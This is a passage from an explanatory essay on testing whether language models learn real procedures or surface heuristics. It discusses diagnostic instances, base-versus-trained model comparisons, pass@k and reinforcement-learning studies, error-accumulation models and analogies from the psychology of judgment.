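| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 |

The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so the extra failures in the right-hand column probably come from handling the notation. The figures leave out wrong answers that became right, so they overstate the loss in accuracy. The new format might also have changed how the models wrote their final answers, which is worth checking because an automatic scorer could then mark correct answers wrong.

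Models also do worse on satisfiability problems in unfamiliar formats. *SATQuest* reports persistent performance gaps between familiar mathematical notation and machine formats or stories. When Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model rewrite each 2-SAT clause as a short passage in a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the fixed wordings. A model that understood each passage 99% of the time would still misread at least one clause in about 39% of 50-clause formulas.

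The control splits the task into two steps. The model first translates the story into plain clauses, which a program compares with the original formula. The model then solves its own translation in a new prompt. If accuracy returns to the level of the fixed wordings, the model had trouble reading the story. If the translation is correct but the answer is still wrong, the model failed to solve the problem.

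## Comparing the trained model with its base model

Suppose a developer trains a model on the non-adjacent sum, and its accuracy on random lists of three numbers rises from 60% to 83%. The training may have taught the model a new procedure, changed how much it relies on heuristics it already had, or only taught it to write its answer in a form the scoring program can read. Testing the trained model alone can't show which of these happened, so the tester has to run the same tests on the base model.

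### What a rise from 60% to 83% can mean

A model that learns only the greedy rule scores 83%, so learning that rule could explain the rise. But the base model may already have followed this rule. If it did so on every list but gave an unreadable answer 28% of the time, it would score 0.72 × 0.83, or about 60%, and learning the answer format would account for the whole rise.

Greater consistency would have the same effect. The base model might give the greedy answer in 72% of its samples and scattered wrong answers in the rest, while the trained model gives the greedy answer every time. The tester can easily check for both cases by scoring only the readable answers and by taking the base model's most common answer over, say, 20 samples of each prompt. If either check brings the base model up to 83%, the training may not have taught it a new rule.

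A larger rise is more informative. Write h for the accuracy of a heuristic on the test and A for the accuracy of the model. At most h of the model's correct answers can come from instances that the heuristic gets right, so its accuracy d on the diagnostic instances must satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{A - h}{1 - h}.$$

For the greedy rule, h is 5/6, so a model that scores 95% must be right on at least 70% of the diagnostic lists. It is right on exactly 70% of them if it gets every other list right. A model that scores 83% could get every diagnostic list wrong.

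The tester should still measure accuracy on diagnostic lists directly and report it next to accuracy on the other lists. For example, a rule that always adds the two outer numbers fails only when the middle number b is larger than a + c, which happens on one list in six.

| Rule | b larger than a + c (1/6 of lists) | b the largest, but less than a + c (1/6) | b not the largest (2/3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
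| Greedy | Right | Wrong | Right | 83% |
| Add the outer numbers | Wrong | Right | Right | 83% |
| Take the larger of those two answers | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

Training that switched a model from the greedy rule to the outer-sum rule would raise its accuracy on the diagnostic lists from 0% to 100% and lower its accuracy on the remaining lists from 100% to 80%, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. The last row is the correct algorithm for lists of three, and a model that already had both heuristics would need only one more comparison to carry it out. Re-weighting heuristics and adding a procedure can therefore differ only slightly on a small task.

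Even a score of 95% doesn't establish that the model makes that comparison. For example, one rule returns b if both outer numbers are below two thirds of b, and a + c otherwise. It scores 94% overall and 89% on the lists that the greedy rule gets wrong, but it returns 5 for [3, 5, 3], where the correct answer is 6. A high score on diagnostic lists rules out the heuristic that the tester used to choose them, but ruling out other heuristics requires lists chosen for those heuristics.

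### Running both models under the same conditions

Both models should get the same instances, so the tester can see which answers changed. If training taught only the greedy rule, every newly correct list will be one that the greedy rule gets right.

Matching the prompts is harder because the trained model was trained on particular wording, while a base model often does better with a few solved examples in the prompt (a few-shot prompt). These examples show the answer format, but they can also reveal the method. Lists on which the greedy rule and the correct algorithm agree, such as [5, 2, 4] with the answer 9 and [1, 6, 2] with the answer 6, show the format without favouring either method. Running both models with and without these examples gives four scores. If the base model matches the trained model only when given the examples, the training probably taught mostly format.

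Sampling temperature controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, but two models at the same temperature can differ a lot in how varied their answers are. The tester can therefore compare them once at the same temperature and once with the temperatures adjusted to make their answers equally varied.

The tester then fits the same surrogate with the same features to each model's answers. Suppose the base model always follows the greedy rule, and the trained model follows it on a random 30% of lists and gives the correct answer on the other 70%. The trained model scores 95%. In a regression on the greedy answer and the correct answer, the weights are 1 and 0 for the base model and 0.3 and 0.7 for the trained model. These weights describe the change well.

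Training usually makes answers less erratic, so the tester should divide each R² by that model's noise ceiling before comparing the two. If both models follow the same greedy rule but training cuts the standard deviation of the random error from 0.4 to 0.2, the raw R² for the greedy answer rises from 0.45 to 0.77.

### Is the base model trying to answer?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, raise a fundamental objection to this kind of comparison. Developers train a base model to continue text plausibly, and a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation. A textbook may present a question, give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that imitates such a page will write the wrong answer too, even if it could have produced the right one. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a public training corpus,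 including one about a common mistake with supply and demand.

They compare the practice to testing a tumour classifier on how well it predicts a patient's gender. Any skill it has at this is incidental, and its errors are little evidence of how a classifier trained to predict gender would behave. Correct answers can be incidental too. Researchers have found circuits in base models that complete a sentence with the name that hasn't yet been repeated, and others that repeat whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the first pattern produces C, the expected conclusion, and the second produces B, both without requiring any logic.

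The objection is much stronger against claims about what a base model can't do than against claims about what it does. If the base model returns 5 for [3, 5, 4], 6 for [4, 6, 5] and the greedy answer on hundreds of other diagnostic lists, the greedy rule predicts its output, whether or not that output counts as an attempt at the task. But if the base model's answers are inconsistent, the tester can't conclude that training added the missing procedure, since the base model may have been continuing some other kind of document.

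Several controls reduce this ambiguity. The tester can put twenty correct examples in the prompt, which makes another correct answer a much more plausible continuation. The tester can also compare the probabilities that the model gives to 5 and 7 as answers to [3, 5, 4], instead of relying on generated text. The best control is probably to fine-tune a copy of the base model on unrelated questions with the same answer format. This teaches the copy to answer questions without teaching it about the sum, so any remaining difference from the fully trained model is easier to attribute to training on the task. None of these controls proves that a model that fails is unable to do the task, because another prompt might still work.

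### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Another way to find out what a base model can do is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it contributes

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

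$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve one problem with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0, the average pass@1 rises from 0.06 to 0.45, while the average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with RLVR. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base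 models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and sampling settings. They left examples out of the prompt because these might have helped the base models reason. As a result, the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so some of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may come from better formatting. At large k, the base models did better despite this disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

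Lucky guesses are a bigger worry, because answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model guessing blindly would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the written solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

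Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new reasoning patterns. The results support the first claim well. Part of the evidence for the second is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this was checked on only two AIME problems. The second claim also need not apply to every kind of training. In the same study, a model trained on written solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning itself can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base, and their models are small and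 old by the standards of late 2026.

A large rise in pass@1 is weak evidence that the model has learned a new procedure. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@1 with the change in pass@256 from the base model, because the two scores can move in opposite directions.

### Why yes-or-no answers need a witness

A model that ignores the formula and guesses "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" with equal probability has a pass@10 of 99.9%. A trained model that always gives the same answer to the same formula, and is right on 95% of formulas, has a pass@k of 95% at every k. The random guesser therefore scores higher at k = 10, and a base model with varied answers can beat its trained version in the same way.

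*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes how pass@k, as k grows, approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. On a yes-or-no question, nearly every model has some chance. The paper instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems the model solves with a probability of at least τ. With τ at 0.9, the coin-tosser scores zero. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would still score 50% on a balanced test, so Cover@τ works best on matched pairs of formulas, where the model gets credit only if it is reliable on both.

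Asking for a witness makes pass@k meaningful again, provided that valid witnesses are rare. In the 2-SAT formulas with 25 ties between variables, 256 random assignments are almost certain to fail. For the non-adjacent sum, rarity depends on the length of the list. A list of three numbers allows only five choices, counting the empty one, so a model that picks at random finds the best one within ten tries 89% of the time. With thirty numbers, a set of 256 random picks would include the best choice only about once in 8,500 sets.

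For unsatisfiable formulas, which have no short certificate in general, pass@k remains nearly useless.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues (2025) found substantial improvements in models such as Qwen2.5-Math even when the rewards were random or incorrect. So when a model improves after training that rewards correct answers, those rewards may not be the reason.

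*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three rewards of this kind, following Shao and colleagues. The first rewards each answer with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. The second rewards only wrong answers. The third rewards the model for repeating its most frequent answer when that answer is wrong.

Random rewards can raise a model's score, although they favour correct and incorrect answers equally and so can't point the model towards the correct ones. The training method samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the others in its group. It also limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, which is called clipping. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), updates under clipped random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output, which is how varied its answers are. If its answers become less varied, a model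 that already prefers the correct answer can score higher by giving it more often, just as the inconsistent greedy model could go from 60% to 83% without learning a rule.

Other researchers suspect memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to data contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to memorization shortcuts that the training activates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that its own training data probably doesn't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, since none of its datasets are among that model's listed sources. Both explanations could be right for different datasets, and in either case the model already contained the useful material before the training began.

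Freshly generated combinatorial instances largely avoid the memorization problem. The tester can address what remains of it by training a second copy of the base model on the same instances with random rewards. If that copy's score also rises from 60% to 83%, the improvement doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

### PermuFormer and a bank of features

A developer who controls the whole training process can also compare a pretrained model with an identical network that starts from random weights. Kvinge (2026) did this in *PermuFormer* for permutations, which are rearrangements of the numbers from 1 to n. PermuFormer is a small transformer (75 million parameters), the type of network behind most language models. Kvinge trained it on 306 tasks, such as composing two permutations or counting the pairs that are out of order. Each permutation could appear in any of six notations.

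He then fine-tuned it on new tasks and compared it with four alternatives: the same network without pretraining, a general language model of similar size called Pythia, a simpler neural network, and a logistic regression. The regression received the permutation along with every property from the pretraining tasks, already computed. These are the accuracies, in percent, with permutations written as plain lists and the simpler network left out:

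| New task | PermuFormer | Same network from scratch | Pythia | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the pattern 231 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Avoids the pattern 1342 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| mHeight | 95.4 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Schubert structure constants | 92.3 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig degree | 65.1 | 56.8 | 73.4 | 59.0 |

A permutation contains the pattern 231 if three of its entries, not necessarily adjacent, appear in the order middle, largest, smallest. The mHeight of a permutation is the largest difference between the first and last entries in any occurrence of another pattern, 3412. The quantities in the last two rows are research-level and have no known simple formula.

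On the pattern 231, a weighted sum of known properties does as well as the transformer, so PermuFormer's score of 94.9% is no evidence that it searches for the pattern. The training set had only 241 examples, and all the models became nearly perfect with more examples. For the harder tasks, we can apply the earlier bound by treating the regression as the heuristic. PermuFormer must be right on at least 45% of the instances that the regression gets wrong for the pattern 1342, and on at least 76% for the Schubert constants. This regression therefore can't fully explain PermuFormer's answers, but a more complicated heuristic might.

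Kvinge fitted the regression to the correct answers rather than to PermuFormer's, so the regression doesn't show whether PermuFormer uses these features. Fitting the same features separately to the answers of PermuFormer and of the network trained from scratch would show whether pretraining changed which features matter. Some of the features also require substantial computation, so they are more than surface statistics.

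The notation results suggest that pretraining helps partly by teaching the model to read the input. For mHeight, the network trained from scratch fell from 98.9% on plain lists to 55.2% when Kvinge wrote the same permutations as cycles. PermuFormer, whose pretraining included translating between notations, fell only from 95.4% to 85.2%. Pretraining didn't help with mHeight on plain lists. For the Schubert constants, it added 27 points even on plain lists, so learning to read the notation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

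### Solvers trained with greedy cues in the prompt

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on seven problems, using 500,000 solved instances of each. One was the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The model learned to write out a solution without code or written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obeying the constraints and for finding solutions close to the best known.

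The prompts contained hints. Along with each city's coordinates, they listed its two nearest neighbours and the distances to them, and the scheduling prompts identified the shortest jobs. Classic greedy methods use these cues, so the model may have learned to follow them.

The trained model does not simply move to the nearest unvisited city each time. That rule produced routes 19% to 26% longer than the best ones, depending on the number of cities, while the model's best of eight attempts was only 0.14% to 1.34% longer. Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the cues. Its routes on the travelling salesman problem averaged 1.17% longer than the best ones, compared with 1.07% for the version with cues, and the losses on two other routing problems were also small.

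This second result shows that a model can learn the task without the cues, but the model trained with them may still depend on them. The model trained without cues might also work out the nearest neighbours from the coordinates. Jiang and colleagues compared their solver with much larger general models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which found valid round trips only 20% of the time. Those models were given a random valid solution in the prompt and only one attempt. A more useful comparison, which is missing, would be with the 7-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, given the same prompts and eight attempts.

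The reinforcement learning stage looks much like what Yue and colleagues describe. After fine-tuning alone, the model often broke a limit slightly to get a better score. On a problem that caps route length, 54% of its solutions were valid, and reinforcement learning raised this to 92%. Jiang and colleagues found that the model needed fewer attempts to reach the same quality after reinforcement learning, and they note that this agrees with Yue and colleagues.

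A tester can check whether the solver merely follows its cues by making the cues false, without changing the trained model. The prompt would keep every coordinate but name two distant cities as the "nearest neighbours", with invented short distances. The best route stays the same, because it depends only on the coordinates. A model that follows the cues will start routing through the false neighbours, while one that works from the coordinates will mostly ignore them. The tester should compare how often the route uses a listed link under true and false cues, since good routes use many nearest-neighbour links anyway. Contradictory prompts might also disrupt even a solver that works from the coordinates, so a milder version could list the third and fourth nearest cities with their true distances.

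The non-adjacent sum makes this test especially clear. Suppose the training prompts always state the largest number, and the tester gives the model [3, 5, 4] with the false statement that the largest number is 4. A model that follows this cue takes the 4, strikes out the 5, adds the 3 and returns 7, which is correct. With the true cue, it returns 5, which is wrong. If a model's accuracy on diagnostic lists rises when the cue is false, the model is almost certainly following the cue.

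## What such tests can and cannot prove

People who run these tests usually want to say how the model gets its answers. They tend to rely on one of three arguments, each of which needs a premise that is false as stated.

### "The answers are predictable from surface statistics, so the model uses them"

1. A surrogate model built on surface statistics predicts the language model's answers on held-out instances.
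2. If a surrogate predicts a system's answers well, the system works out its answers from the surrogate's features.
3. Therefore, the language model works out its answers from surface statistics.

Step 2 is false. The sum of three random numbers explains 72% of the variance in a perfect solver's answers and 53% of the variance in the greedy solver's, even though neither solver ever adds all three numbers.

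Psychologists met this problem when they fitted regressions to human judgements. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes a judge who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts about each. A weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.948 with the ratings. When the judge rated the same people again several days later, the two sets of ratings correlated only 0.876. Hoffman corrected for this inconsistency, much as a tester divides by a noise ceiling, and found that the weighted sum predicted the ratings essentially perfectly.

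He still denied that perfect prediction would mean anyone had "discovered" the mental process. Suppose the formula

$$J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

predicts a judge's ratings from two scores X and Y. The formula J = X + Y predicts them equally well, so the ratings give no reason to think that the judge uses one rather than the other. (This holds only if X + Y is never negative. For X = −3 and Y = 1, the root gives 2 and the sum gives −2, so a tester could separate the two formulas with scores like these.)

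Hoffman called such a model a paramorphic representation. He took the term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a correct formula doesn't determine the structure.

Weighted sums fit many judgements that nobody makes by computing a weighted sum. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cites his 1974 review with Bernard Corrigan, *Linear Models in Decision Making*, and says that such paramorphic models succeed where the predictors have a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value of any predictor goes with a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. The true relationship doesn't have to be linear.

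For example, imagine a judge who multiplies two independent scores, each spread evenly between 1 and 2. With mean μ = 1.5 and variance σ² = 1/12, a regression that only adds the scores reaches

$$R^2 = \frac{2\mu^2}{2\mu^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 0.98.$$

The judge never adds anything, but a weighted sum explains 98% of the variance.

The non-adjacent sum also meets this condition, because raising a number never lowers the best sum. The greedy rule doesn't meet it. On [3, 3.9, 4], it takes the 4 and the 3 and returns 7, but if the middle number rises to 4.1, it takes only that number and returns 4.1. This helps explain why a weighted sum of the three numbers fits the perfect solver's answers better (R² = 0.93) than the greedy rule's (R² = 0.80).

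The weights are hard to interpret too. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that linear models with random weights predict outcomes better than judges. Dawes and Corrigan found the same, and equal weights did better still. In one example from the 1979 article, three equally weighted measures of graduate students correlated 0.48 with later ratings by their teachers, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights on held-out students. If very different weights predict about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that a system uses any particular set.

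Hoffman nearly forgot his own warning. One psychologist he described rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and said he looked for patterns, such as two scores that mattered only when both were extreme. A model built from this description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, though he admitted that generalizing from one person was reckless. But a plain sum could fit well even if the psychologist did exactly what he said. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgements and found that non-linear models fitted them better than the linear one.

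A regression can give a large weight to a cue that the judge ignores if it omits a correlated cue that the judge uses. Hoffman considers a judge who sees a student's school record and the father's IQ, which are correlated, but uses only the school record. He argues that the father's IQ would get no weight, and he is right if the regression includes the school record. If the researcher leaves out the school record and the correlation between the two cues is 0.8, the father's IQ alone explains up to 64% of the variance in the judgements. Researchers testing a language model cannot be sure that their predictors include the feature it uses.

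The tester can repair the argument by replacing step 2 with the claim that, on these instances, the surface rule predicts the model's answers and certain named rivals don't. This requires diagnostic instances and supports the smaller conclusion that the surface rule describes the model better than those rivals do.

### "It fails on a valid transformation, so it lacks the algorithm"

1. The transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way.
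2. The model is right on the original instance and wrong on the transformed one.
3. A model that had the algorithm would be right on both.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the algorithm.

Step 3 is true of a program on a reliable computer, but not of a person doing long addition, who knows the method and still makes mistakes. If each step goes wrong independently with probability r, a correct procedure of n steps succeeds with probability $(1-r)^n$. With r at 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Any transformation that adds steps will then lower accuracy. For instance, adding zeros to the end of a list never changes the best sum, but it gives a model that goes through the whole list more chances to make a mistake.

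Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that this simple formula fits real models badly, and they derive another. They assume that a real model behaves like an ideal network that always produces the right token, but with slightly wrong settings. Its output, a long list of numbers, therefore differs a little from the ideal output, and the model produces a wrong token once this difference passes a threshold τ.

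The difference grows with the size of the task, c, such as the length of the list. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token, and the real model gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore. The tokens in these tasks come from a small set, such as the ten digits, so the resulting errors can point in the same direction and add up in proportion to c.

Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest difference has q independent components, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2c^2$. With $r = q\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the accuracy is the probability that the difference stays below the threshold:

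$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)} \int_0^{q/(2rc^2)} t^{q/2-1} e^{-t}\, dt,$$

where Γ(q/2) is the same integral taken to infinity. The two fitted numbers are r, which measures the noise, and q, which they interpret as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The average squared difference reaches the threshold when c is $1/\sqrt{r}$, and accuracy drops steeply around that size.

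They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. One of the tasks was the non-adjacent sum. The prompt included pseudocode for the recurrence, and the model had to mark which numbers it chose. Their fitted values put $1/\sqrt{r}$ at 88 numbers for Flash, 82 for Pro and 51 for R1, which gives these accuracies, in percent:

| | 25 numbers | 50 numbers | 75 numbers | 100 numbers |
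|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 61 | 23 | 9 |
| Independent errors, matched to Flash at 100 | 76 | 57 | 43 | 33 |

Flash goes from almost perfect to wrong two times out of three when the list doubles from 50 to 100 numbers. The formula produces that drop without assuming that the model changes its procedure. If errors were independent, accuracy would decline much more gradually.

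The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, so that no single network with fixed errors could represent it. To test this, they gave the models an explicit procedure: split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse again and join. They avoided the word "addition" so that the models wouldn't use methods learned in training. With this prompt, the results for all three models followed the formula's curve.

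This is better evidence than the good fits alone, because the suspicion led to a prediction that could have failed. Some doubt remains because Pro's fitted q on the prescribed procedure was 0.56, or about half a competing token, which is hard to interpret.

Another prediction was that labelling each digit with its position would help the models attend to the right digits. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash multiply numbers by first writing them as polynomials, which pair each digit with a power of x. Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt, and its $1/\sqrt{r}$ rose from about 7 digits to 16. But the polynomial prompt also changes the steps of the calculation, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

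The fits don't confirm the explanation based on attention either. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would grow with c instead of c², and a formula using c fits equally well when averaged over all tasks and models. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret, and they chose the normal distribution for simplicity. Their formula is therefore itself a paramorphic representation, which predicts accuracy well without establishing what happens inside the network.

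That is enough to refute step 3 as a general claim. Dziri and colleagues had taken falling accuracy on multiplication and the non-adjacent sum as a sign that transformers can't reliably compose many simple steps. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) had reported that reasoning models' performance collapsed on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the solver moves disks between pegs without ever putting a larger one on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a simple rule for finding each move and still saw the same drop, which suggests that finding a method was not the main problem. But because the prompts supplied the method, the results are little evidence of whether the models would find one unaided.

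### Telling noise from a heuristic

Falling accuracy on longer inputs doesn't prove that a model's errors are noise, because heuristics can also fail more often on long inputs. A long random list almost always contains a stretch where the greedy rule fails, such as 3, 5, 4 between two very small numbers. To distinguish noise from a heuristic, the tester has to look at which instances the model gets wrong and what it answers.

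Short diagnostic lists are the most useful. On [60, 61, 60], the correct answer is 120 and the greedy answer is 61. A model that runs the recurrence with small errors should almost never fail here, because the list is short and the two totals are far apart. It is more likely to fail on [30, 61, 30], where the totals are 61 and 60. A model that follows the greedy rule should get the first list wrong and the second right, so the two accounts make opposite predictions about which list is harder.

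Where the errors occur also matters, because a greedy model errs only on diagnostic lists, while random errors appear on every kind of list.

Wrong answers often help distinguish the recurrence from the greedy rule. On [3, 5, 4, 6], the recurrence stores 3, 5, 7 and 11. If a model writes 6 instead of 5 at the second step but otherwise applies the recurrence correctly, it gets 3, 6, 7 and 12. No permitted choice gives a total as large as 12. The greedy rule always makes a permitted choice, so it can never return too much. Answers that are too large are therefore good evidence against a purely greedy model.

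Running the same list again can help distinguish a greedy model from one that makes random slips. A greedy model gives the same wrong answer every time, while random slips produce different answers, the most common of which is usually correct. The test is not fully conclusive, because in Raju and Netrapalli's account the error depends on the input rather than on random sampling, so a noisy algorithm could also repeat a mistake on the same list. Repeated mistakes are stronger evidence of a heuristic if the tester used it to predict them in advance.

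When a transformation adds no work, a drop in accuracy is harder to explain by accumulated errors. Reversing a list, for example, keeps its length and its numbers. If accuracy is reliably lower on reversed lists, the model's procedure must depend on direction in some way, though a right-to-left sweep with errors might too. The lower accuracy refutes the claim that the model is reliable on the whole domain, but it doesn't show that the model has no correct procedure.

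### "It passes every test, so it has the algorithm"

1. The model passes every test.
2. Every heuristic on the tester's list fails at least one of them.
3. The list contains every alternative to the intended algorithm.
4. Therefore, the model has the intended algorithm.

People rarely state step 3, and it is almost never true.

An unlisted heuristic may fail so rarely that the tests miss it. A rule that is wrong on one random list in 1,000 passes 1,000 random tests with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. More tests help, but only for the kind of list being tested. A model could run the recurrence on lists of up to 50 numbers and switch to the greedy rule on longer ones, and no number of tests on the shorter lists would expose the switch. Raju and Netrapalli's suspicion about Pro shows that this is plausible.

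On a small domain, a model could also have memorised the answers. There are only 1,000 lists of three digits, and a table of their best sums takes up very little space. Such a table gives the right answer for every one of these lists, so it isn't a heuristic as defined here. But it isn't the recurrence either, and it has no entries for lists of four digits. Testing a model on all 1,000 lists therefore shows which function it computes on them, but not what procedure it uses.

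A model cannot store a complete table of answers when the domain is large enough. There are ten billion lists of ten digits and $10^{30}$ lists of thirty. If a model is right on thousands of fresh lists of thirty digits, it must be computing most of each answer somehow, even if it has memorised small parts of the computation.

Correct answers also can't distinguish between algorithms with identical outputs, such as the left-to-right and right-to-left sweeps, or the different algorithms that networks can learn for modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. A model's errors and the amount of work it does can sometimes distinguish them. Trying every permitted choice on a list of thirty numbers takes over two million attempts, so a model that answers after a few hundred tokens isn't writing out that search. Making more mistakes when the difficult choices are near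 the end of the list may also be a clue to the direction of a model's sweep.

### The two-step task

Psychology has a well-studied example of the same problem. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues asked whether people plan ahead or repeat whatever was rewarded before. Both strategies often lead to the same choice, so the researchers designed a task in which they would lead to different ones.

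Each trial starts with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the rest, while B does the opposite. In each state, the person makes a second choice, which may bring a monetary reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses A, arrives in b by the rare route, and wins. A person who repeats rewarded choices will be more likely to choose A again. A planner knows that B is the usual way to reach b and will tend to switch to B. Daw and colleagues measured this with a logistic regression, which can be written as

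$$\log\frac{P(\text{stay})}{1 - P(\text{stay})} = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_T T + \beta_{RT}\,RT.$$

Here "stay" means repeating the previous first choice, R is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and T is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. Repeating rewarded choices makes only $\beta_R$ positive. Planning makes the interaction coefficient, $\beta_{RT}$, positive.

Both effects were statistically clear among 17 people who each made about 200 first choices. Daw and colleagues rejected the explanation that people only repeat rewarded choices, and concluded that people combine this habit with planning. When they fitted a model containing both strategies, planning had a median weight of 39%.

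Accuracy would not have distinguished a planner from an agent that repeats rewarded choices. In simulations for *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found that the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the other agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning does not improve accuracy on this task.

Researchers who want to study animals need a version of the task in which planning earns more rewards. Akam and colleagues simulated one with common transitions on 80% of trials and no second choice. The chance of reward was 80% in one state and 20% in the other, and these swapped every 50 trials. The planner now won 64.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the agent that repeats rewarded choices. But that second agent also showed the interaction between reward and transition, even though it was designed to ignore transitions.

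The cause is a missing predictor. Suppose a is currently the better state, so A is the correct choice. A reward after a common transition, or no reward after a rare one, then follows A with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.8,$$

and follows B with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.2.$$

These are the events after which a planner repeats its choice. They mostly follow correct choices, which the agent was already more likely to repeat from earlier learning. When Akam and colleagues added a predictor for whether the previous choice was correct, the false interaction disappeared and the planner's interaction shrank by about a third.

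They then built two agents that pass the corrected test without planning, that is, without working out what their next choice will lead to. One, called reward-as-cue, learns a fixed response to each of the four possible outcomes. It chooses A after a reward in a or a failure in b, and otherwise chooses B. If it chose A and won in b, it switches to B, just as a planner would. The other, called latent-state, estimates which state is currently better and has a fixed choice for each case. If it starts out 50% confident that a is better, a single reward in a raises that to 80%.

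| Agent | Interaction in the simple regression | Interaction after the correction | Influence of earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats rewarded choices | Yes | No | Fades gradually |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Fades gradually |
| Reward-as-cue | Yes | Yes | Last trial only |
| Latent-state | Yes | Yes | Fades gradually |

Looking at earlier trials distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent from a planner, but the latent-state agent still looks like one. Akam and colleagues could tell the agents apart by fitting each agent's full model to the data and comparing the likelihoods, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 simulated trials for each agent. They warn that real datasets are much smaller and that real subjects may mix strategies.

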